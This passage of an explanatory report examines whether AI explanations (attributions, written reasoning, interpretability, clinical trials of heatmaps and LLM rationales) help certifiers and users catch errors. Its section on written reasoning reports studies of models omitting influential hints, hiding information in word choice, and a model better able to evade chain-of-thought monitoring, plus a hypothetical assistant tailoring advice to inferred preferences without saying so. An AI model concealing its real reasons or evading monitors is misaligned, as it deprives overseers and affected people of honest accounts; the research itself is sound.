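Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the attribution can't guarantee a better result than chance. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds at all to small changes in the input.

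The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline data include values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to behave one way near the current input and differently elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks are this flexible, but linear models aren't. In the original pump example, vibration contributed 0.30 and was 0.6 above its average, so an engineer who knows the model is linear can calculate vibration's weight as 0.30 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.

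The theorem covers the worst case, so attributions could still work well on typical models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets, moved inputs up and down by up to 10% of their range, and compared the effects with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at identifying which direction would raise the output and which inputs the output was sensitive to. Methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the current input, such as LIME, did better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

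A more recent test had a similar result. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model and compared its importance scores with the effects of altering each feature. The scores had a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, where 1 would be perfect, and they didn't reliably indicate the direction of the effects.

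When a certifier has a specific question about a model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with different inputs. For example, the maker of the fracture software could test whether it relies on a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray by erasing the marker from 500 images and counting how many results change. The certifier has to suspect the marker first, and an attribution may help with that even if it can't settle the question.

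Correlated inputs cause a separate problem. If a pump's vibration and temperature usually rise together, two equally accurate models may rely on different readings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that in such cases no faithful ranking of inputs can both put every pair in order and stay the same across equally good models.

### Whether written reasoning mentions the real cause

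Researchers can test a language model's written reasoning by adding something that may influence its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in an influential 2025 study of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions. The average rate of mentioning the hint was 69.7%. The rate varied by model, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and by hint.

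| What the hint said | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Hospitals should worry most about the first two rows, because patients' notes often contain earlier conclusions and senior doctors' opinions. A model could repeat a doctor's mistaken diagnosis from the notes and present it as its own analysis of the symptoms.

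These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's main figures come from using a language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which looked for key phrases first, averaged 82.6% on the same cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure, and Young suggests that more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement may partly explain the increase. A regulator couldn't set a meaningful minimum rate without also specifying the hints and the judging method.

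People who read only the final answer learn less than those who also read the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 93% and zero. A hospital that wants to investigate errors should therefore keep the reasoning as well as the answer. But even the full reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites evidence from inside networks that some models reach an answer early and then keep producing reasoning.

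Tests that put a hint in the question are also easier than real use, where models often get information from files and databases. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by giving them information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or through a software tool. It checked whether each model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. All 15 models stated this less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them state it more often.

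The study concerned opinions rather than engineering, but something similar could happen with a maintenance assistant. If it read a plant's emails and inferred that managers wanted to avoid a shutdown, it might recommend postponing a repair without mentioning the emails.

Hints test for only one kind of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three:

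- The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification afterwards. Tests with hints can reveal this.
- The model needs the written steps to compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can alter or remove steps and see whether performance falls as expected.
- The model hides information in its choice of words. Researchers can paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance falls.

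Davies and Bearman found in October 2026 that none of the three leading US developers reports a full set of such tests. Some newer models may also be harder to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, compared with its predecessor, the model can better control its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring.

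There is also a more positive result. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models to make decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other language models then predicted each model's decision on a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The measure was

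gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 75% to 82.5%, for example, it would eliminate 30% of the errors (0.075 ÷ 0.25), for a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that explanations by other models lack.

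However, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because a model can give a different answer and explanation each time it is asked the same question. A certifier would at least need to repeat each test many times. The evidence supports using a model's written reasoning to find leads in an investigation, but that reasoning is misleading too often to establish the cause of an output by itself.

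### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to trace the computations inside a network. The main advantage for certifiers is that researchers can test their explanations by intervening in the network. If they think a group of neurons handles a particular task, they can switch those neurons off and see whether the model fails at that task.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025) further trained Gemma-3-1b-it, a small language model, on questions and answers about boiling water reactors, then found the six neurons in one of its last layers whose average activity had changed most. To test their role, Lee set the neurons' output to zero and scored the model's answers with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer.

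| Version of the model | Average BLEU score |
|---|---|
| Before the reactor training | 0.027 |
| After the reactor training | 0.150 |
| After the training, with six neurons silenced | 0.139 |

Silencing the neurons made some answers much less useful. The trained model's answer to a question about a station blackout included the steam-driven systems that would keep water in the reactor. With the neurons silenced, its answer covered only the loss of power and the reactor shutdown.

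The results don't yet support Lee's presentation of the method as a path to "nuclear-grade" assurance. Silencing the neurons removed 0.011 of the 0.123 points gained in training, or about 9%, so most of the improvement must depend on other parts of the model. Lee doesn't report what happens after silencing six other neurons, which might have had a similar effect. Lee also chose and tested the neurons using the same questions. As Lee acknowledges, BLEU doesn't measure factual accuracy. "Open the valve" and "close the valve" would get similar scores despite being opposite instructions.

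A certifier would need to see that the intervention has the predicted effect on new questions, and that similar changes elsewhere in the network don't have that effect. To claim that the model can't fail in a certain way, the developer would also have to show that no other part of the network can produce the failure. This is much harder, because a successful intervention shows one route to an output but doesn't rule out others.

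More modest uses seem closer to being practical. Lee suggests recording the normal activity of important neurons and flagging deviations while the model is in service. An operator could use such a monitor without a full explanation of the network if tests showed how many failures it missed and how many false alarms it raised. Some researchers have moved in a similar direction. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how a research team began judging its work by measurable results on safety-related tasks with current models.

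### Does a readable model avoid the problem?

Rudin proposes avoiding all these difficulties by using an inherently interpretable model, which is its own explanation. But this helps only if the inputs are meaningful and the model is small.

The inputs matter because a simple formula can hide a complicated network. Suppose the pump's score is 0.2 + 0.5 × A + 0.3 × B, where a neural network calculates A and B from 2,000 sensor readings. The formula is as short as before, but nobody can check the alarm without knowing what A and B represent. Vinuesa and colleagues describe networks called autoencoders, which compress data into a few numbers like these. In their example, an autoencoder reduces a video of a pendulum to two numbers, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. An engineer can measure both and check them against the network's values. For a whole power plant, the compressed numbers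 may not match anything an engineer can measure, and then nobody could check the alarm.

How small a model must be depends on who reads it. A decision tree with 15 levels of yes-or-no questions can have up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 end points. A technician can easily follow the 15 questions behind one alarm, but a certifier who wants to know how the tree behaves in every situation has thousands of end points to check. A tree with five levels has at most 32, which a certifier could review in an afternoon.

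Vinuesa and colleagues argue that a complex system can still be explainable if people can break it down into simpler steps, as they do when they learn to operate a nuclear reactor. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of size when the steps are fairly separate, like the modules that the nuclear regulators suggest. A certifier would still have to test the steps together. For example, if one model estimates a bearing's condition and another uses that estimate to schedule repairs, a small error in the estimate could push the scheduling model past a threshold and delay a repair by months.

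## Do explanations help people catch the system's errors?

Most trials find that explanations do little to help people notice when an AI system is wrong, and some find that explanations make people more likely to accept its mistakes. Explanations can still raise confidence and sometimes average accuracy, so whether they seem to work depends on what a trial measures. They are most useful when a person can quickly check them against something other than the AI.

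### Trust, performance and error detection

A trial can measure whether people trust a system, whether they make better decisions overall, or whether they reject its wrong outputs. An explanation is a safeguard only if it helps people reject wrong outputs. Greater trust is dangerous if the system is less reliable than people believe, and better overall performance can hide over-reliance, which means accepting wrong outputs.

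Suppose the fracture software is right about 90 of 100 X-rays. Without explanations, radiologists accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If they are correct only when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one, they get 72 + 6 = 78 X-rays right. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, and get 81 + 3 = 84 right. Their accuracy rises by six percentage points, but they catch only three of the software's ten errors instead of six.

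Some studies can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI will improve their performance.

Over-reliance can be severe even when the AI gives no reasons, so explanations have plenty of room to help. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The review also gives figures from a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The first ten suggestions from a supposed AI were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

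### The 2023 trial

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI system's errors in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

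Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to get explanations as well and 231 to get only the predictions. The explanations were saliency maps, shown as heatmaps over the X-rays. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

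| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians can miss a model's bias even when an explanation should make it fairly easy to spot. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The heatmaps explaining its predictions highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

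With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Even with a 7.2-point benefit from heatmaps, the biased model would have lowered clinicians' accuracy by about four points.

A clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone still has to guess that the model is estimating age. A written explanation might help more because it could give the reason directly.

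### Later medical trials

The strongest evidence for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone.

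Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. Their figures for how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support this conclusion.

| Advice | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were right | Followed when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 80.0% |
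| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists rejected far more wrong advice when GPT-4 gave its reasoning than when it gave the list, but hardly any more than when it gave the diagnosis alone. Part of the gain in accuracy probably came from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. The reasoning group was still ahead after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But in cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong, the researchers found no significant benefit from the reasoning.

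Citations look more promising, because a doctor can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians a language model that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians answered each question alone, judged whether the sources supported the model's answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

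The abandoned answers show how citations can mislead. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the level of support at random, so a physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have read the source more generously. Still, a doctor can read a genuine source carefully and come away with the wrong answer. The result is therefore a warning for any rule that relies on clinicians to check the basis of a recommendation, as the US exemption for decision-support software does.

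Explanations seem to have made people worse at catching the system's errors in a study of skin lesions published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The participants were primary care doctors and lay people (Digital Health Insights, 2026). HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians performed best and resisted wrong advice better when they saw only the prediction. Explanations written by a language model raised people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing.

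In smaller studies of medical images, explanations added little to the benefit of the predictions themselves. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding similar training images as explanations cut it to 14.3, but this was not a significant change, and some participants got worse.

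Explanations also failed to help people catch the AI's errors in two studies outside medicine. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, mostly when it was wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on visual puzzles. When the AI's answer was wrong, 33.7% of people's answers were right before they saw an explanation, and the same share were right afterwards.

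*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis by Felix Haag, finds that people perform better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but only a little better than when they see the AI's output without an explanation. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference on average.

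One exception is a study described in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, in which clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The review also found over-reliance in some studies, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. Regulators therefore shouldn't assume that explanations never help, but a manufacturer who relies on them to help users catch errors should test them on cases where the system is wrong.

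### Control rooms and the Idaho survey

Such a test matters just as much for control rooms, where operators may have less time than the doctors in these trials. A technical demonstration can't replace it. Mehmeti and colleagues, for example, don't describe testing their air traffic charts with controllers. In *Explainable AI Models for Enhancing Operator Reliability During Reactor Design-Based Accidents*, Najar and Wang (2026) trained models to identify reactor accidents from the concentrations of radioactive substances. They explained the models' misclassifications and checked the explanations against engineering principles. This could help a developer fix the models, but an operator in an accident doesn't yet know which outputs are wrong.

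Such a trial should compare how many bad proposals controllers accept, and how long they take, with and without explanations. It would need enough bad proposals to give a clear result. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong output. The low error rate is reassuring, but it leaves few errors for comparing displays. Researchers can plant errors, as Jabbour and colleagues did in half of their AI cases, but people who see errors that often may become more alert than a controller who sees one a month.

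Idaho National Laboratory instead surveyed people in the nuclear industry for their opinions. At a 2023 conference on nuclear plant instrumentation, Walker and colleagues showed attendees a version of an app that diagnoses pump faults. This version displayed the model's confidence, trends in the readings, historical data and a chart of the most important inputs. Thirty-two people answered the survey.

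| Opinion | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app showed enough information to trust its recommendation | 27 | 5 | 0 |
| The chart of important inputs made the recommendation more comfortable to accept | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| I would be comfortable deciding without fully understanding the algorithm | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| I would trust the model over my own contrary conclusion | 7 | 16 | 9 |

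Only 11 of the 32 people said they were comfortable acting on a recommendation without understanding the algorithm. The report's summary still says that people would probably be comfortable doing so if the app gave them enough information to trust it. It bases this on a correlation of about 0.6 between the answers to the first and third questions, which means that people who were happier with the information tended to be more comfortable.

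The survey would have shown little about safety even if every respondent had agreed. Most respondents were probably not the maintenance staff for whom the laboratory designed the app, and the survey didn't test whether they could spot a wrong diagnosis. What people say about explanations can also be a poor guide to what they do. Nicolson and colleagues cite *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, in which intensive-care doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. In Nicolson and colleagues' own study, however, people who found the explanations helpful tended to improve.

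One survey respondent said they would study the data the first time the model disagreed with them, and would be more willing to accept its later output if the model proved right. This is a natural way to build trust, but it can lead to over-reliance. The radiologists in the mammogram study, for example, had seen ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began.

### When an explanation helps

An explanation has to make checking an output cheaper than doing the task again. The cost of finding an error is

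minutes per error caught = minutes per check ÷ (share of outputs that are wrong × share of errors the check catches)

Suppose an AI system wrongly diagnoses 2% of pumps, and an engineer can redo a diagnosis in ten minutes and catch 95% of the errors. The engineer then spends 10 ÷ (0.02 × 0.95), or about 526 minutes, for each error caught. If an explanation lets the engineer check a diagnosis in one minute and catch 80% of errors, that falls to about 63 minutes. But if checking with the explanation takes nine minutes, it rises to about 563 minutes, and the engineer would do better to ignore the explanation and redo the diagnosis. Where a missed error could be very dangerous, redoing the diagnosis may be worthwhile even when the one-minute check is available, because it catches more errors.

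The explanation also has to point to something the person can verify without relying on the AI. An engineer can check "Bearing temperature is 95°C" if the pump has a separate thermometer, but can't check "Temperature contributed 0.3 to the score" because there is no independent way to know what the contribution should be. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that whether people can verify a claim themselves predicts their reliance better than whether they get an explanation.

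A fact can be easy to verify and still not show that the output is right. The thermometer may confirm that the pump is at 95°C, but if the pump normally runs that hot, this is no evidence of a fault. Some of the physicians in the citation study may have had the same problem, able to confirm what a source said but not always whether it settled their question.

Agreement within an AI system can mislead people in a similar way. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Some also saw the AI's conclusion from each source. When the two conclusions agreed, this group followed the advice more often, although it was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing them made no difference to decisions. A control-room display that shows two parts of an AI agreeing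 could therefore make an operator more confident without good reason, unless tests show that agreement makes errors less likely.

Explanations can help people catch errors if they supply information that people lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. Explanations reliably helped people detect deception, but did little to help them judge whether a review was positive, because the explanations told them little that they couldn't already see. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss. Engineers monitoring a pump, for example, might already notice high vibration but overlook that it began after a valve change, so the display should mention the valve change.

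EASA's definition requires an explanation to arrive while the person can still act on it, but an explanation can also come too early. HospiMedica reports that people in the skin study relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before forming their own view. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses and late ones had little effect. These findings are compatible because early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. To catch errors, a person should ideally form a judgement first, then see the AI's output and have time to reconsider. An air traffic controller with two minutes to separate two aircraft may not be able to do this.

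### Uncertainty displays, warnings and training

A display of uncertainty shows people which outputs to check without having to explain any of them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such a display on 72 physicians who had received AI training. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, coloured green, amber or red like a traffic light. The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

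The ratings came from three other language models made by different developers, so they were closer to a second opinion than to an explanation. They may have worked unusually well here because the researchers had planted the errors, and there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. Real errors could be harder to flag if the models learned from similar data. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it doesn't show which helped.

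A model's confidence can be badly wrong, especially on unfamiliar inputs. Walker and colleagues tested this by predicting a pump motor's temperature from unusual readings. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true temperature 95% of the time. One type of model produced intervals that did so for 43% of the readings closest to the training data and only 4% of those furthest from it. Another type's intervals nearly always contained the true temperature for readings far from the training data, but they were too wide to be useful.

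Walker and colleagues therefore propose a separate warning based on how far a reading is from the training data, but they didn't test whether operators respond well to it. Such warnings would also miss errors on familiar inputs. The biased pneumonia model would probably have triggered none, because 83-year-old hospital patients are common.

Training alone seems insufficient. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. After adjustment, those offered recommendations with errors in three of six cases scored 14.0 percentage points lower than those offered error-free ones. About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so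 the course may have prevented a larger drop. Some of the difference may also reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice, since the comparison group was offered correct recommendations in every case.

Designers can also make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Mishra and colleagues note that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. For a plant with thousands of routine diagnoses, that effort could cancel out the benefit of using AI.

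Warnings can make thorough checking practical by limiting it to the outputs most likely to be wrong. In the pump example, if a warning marks 10% of the diagnoses and these contain half of the errors, one in ten of the marked diagnoses is wrong. Redoing the marked diagnoses takes about 105 minutes per error caught, instead of 526. The other half of the errors are in the unmarked diagnoses, which engineers may check less carefully because there is no warning.

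## When should a regulator accept lower accuracy for explainability?

A regulator should accept a less accurate but more explainable model if it is safer overall, or if fairness requires rules that people can inspect. A simpler model can be safer because engineers can verify it more thoroughly than testing would allow, or because operators catch more of its errors. Simpler models don't always have these benefits, and for many uses, including most medical imaging, the more accurate black box is the better choice.

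### The case for readable models

Rudin holds that high-stakes decisions should rely on inherently interpretable models, and reported in 2018 that she had not yet found such a decision that needed a complete black box. She suggests two rules. The stricter would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task, so that others could judge whether the extra accuracy was worth having. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, opposing black boxes for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary" and expressing doubt that they ever are.

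Neither of Rudin's rules would require giving up accuracy. The ban would matter mostly for data in tables, where interpretable models are often nearly as accurate as black boxes, and seldom for images. A regulator would still have to decide what counts as equal performance. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 88% to 92%, so the test could easily miss a real gap of one or two percentage points. A company that profits from a black box also has little reason to look hard for an interpretable model.

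Rudin also argues that complex models can be less accurate in use than in tests. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff get 1% of them wrong, the chance of at least one mistake per person is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

For a three-rule model that uses only age, sex and past offences, the chance of an input mistake is about 3%, and Rudin reports that this model is about as accurate as COMPAS. A mistake in one of three inputs will usually matter more than a mistake in one of 130, so the practical difference between the models is smaller than the difference between these figures. COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks people could follow it if the company published it, so the example supports transparency more than simplicity.

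### The case for tested accuracy

Where readable models are less accurate, the main objection to them comes from the philosopher Alex John London. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote his argument that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without knowing why it works. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

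Suppose 10,000 patients have a cancer that a black box detects 95% of the time and a readable model 92% of the time. The readable model misses 300 more cancers, so its supporters have to say what patients gain in return. A good explanation is not enough by itself, because plausible explanations have misled doctors before. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was wrong.

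Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that a more accurate system doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors may ignore a system that they don't understand. For example, suppose doctors working alone are right 80% of the time. They follow a black box that is 95% accurate in 60% of cases, and a readable model that is 92% accurate in 90% of cases. If they choose which cases to follow at random, then

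black box: 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89%

readable model: 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 80% ≈ 91%

The less accurate model gives better results here. But doctors who follow a system more readily may also follow more of its mistakes, as they did in several of the explanation trials. This reply is a reason to measure patients' outcomes instead of the model's accuracy. A trial that gave doctors each system could show which is better, and nobody would have to decide in advance how much explainability is worth.

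Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the comparison with drugs. They point out that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines because somebody has to understand how such a complex tool can fail. They also see no need to choose between testing and explanation. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation can help developers discard a medically implausible model before they start one. Software also differs from drugs because a drug's chemistry is the same in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy, as Rudin notes, can drop substantially when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment.

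Cinà and colleagues would decide case by case whether to trade accuracy for explainability. A tool that speeds up image reconstruction might need no explanation, they suggest, but a tool that predicts complications might need one if doctors have to evaluate the reasons for the predicted risk.

### The risk of false reassurance

Other critics accept that opacity is a problem but doubt that current explanations solve it. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) calls for developers to validate systems rigorously on many different populations instead of relying on explanations of individual outputs. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues that post-hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how a black box works. It warns that changing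 a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation, and that an investigator may have to combine partial explanations of several black boxes in one system.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues point out that requiring post-hoc explanations could reduce accuracy, even though adding one to a finished model doesn't. If a regulator approves only models that a simpler model can approximate well, developers may avoid the complex models that work best on images or genetic data. The researchers would rather see more clinical trials of higher-risk devices. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output responds.

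*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends imperfect explanations on the grounds that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, yet people rely on them. Scientists also learn from models that they know to be simplifications. The paper cites a study in which saliency maps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than the black box's output alone did. Most trials have found less benefit, so an explanation's usefulness has to be tested separately for each device and group of users. These positions are compatible with letting manufacturers offer an explanation that has passed such a test, but they give little support to requiring one for every device.

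### What doctors owe their patients

A patient may have a claim to an explanation even if the explanation makes no difference to accuracy. Sune Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, discusses an AI system that recommends a double mastectomy for a breast cancer patient. The doctor can say that the system is very accurate, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Holm argues that the patient and doctor then lack information they need to decide together. He limits this claim to shared decisions and accepts that validation may be enough for other decisions.

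Any such explanation would have to suit the patient. Ploug and Søren Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reply that patients need a justification, meaning good reasons for the decision, whether or not the algorithm relied on them. If an AI system predicts that a patient will die within a year, explaining the calculation doesn't settle whether the doctor should tell the patient. If an algorithm allocates donated organs, the important question is whether the resulting distribution is fair.

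In the breast cancer case, the doctor could justify the operation with trial results for patients with similar tumours, without knowing how the AI system reached its recommendation. This would give the patient much of what Holm asks for. But if the only reason to prefer the operation is that the AI recommended it, the doctor has no such justification, and the patient has to rely on the system's track record.

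Babic, Cohen and Savulescu also describe an otherwise fair and transparent organ-allocation algorithm that reduces patients' chances of getting an organ if they drive a red sports car. Understanding this algorithm would make people trust it less, so understanding isn't sufficient for trust. The example also shows why transparency matters, because if few patients drive red sports cars, nobody may notice the rule from the overall distribution of organs, but anyone who reads the algorithm can find it.

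The argument for giving up accuracy is strongest when a model helps allocate scarce resources. Babic, Gerke and colleagues otherwise oppose explainability requirements for medical devices, but they would accept a less accurate interpretable model for deciding who gets a limited number of dialysis machines, because they think procedural fairness justifies the lost accuracy. A more accurate prediction of kidney damage doesn't settle who should be treated first, and patients who lose out can challenge a published rule.

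*Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) proposes "institutional explanations", which need not reduce accuracy. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring describe these as covering why people should trust the company, how it tried to avoid bias, and how it worked with the system's users. They would help a patient decide whether to trust the system in general, but not whether to accept a particular operation.

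People's priorities also depend on the setting. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields. Interviews with 20 finance professionals in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) suggest that they treat accuracy and legal compliance as prerequisites, while ease of understanding affects whether they trust and use a tool.

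### What testing can't show

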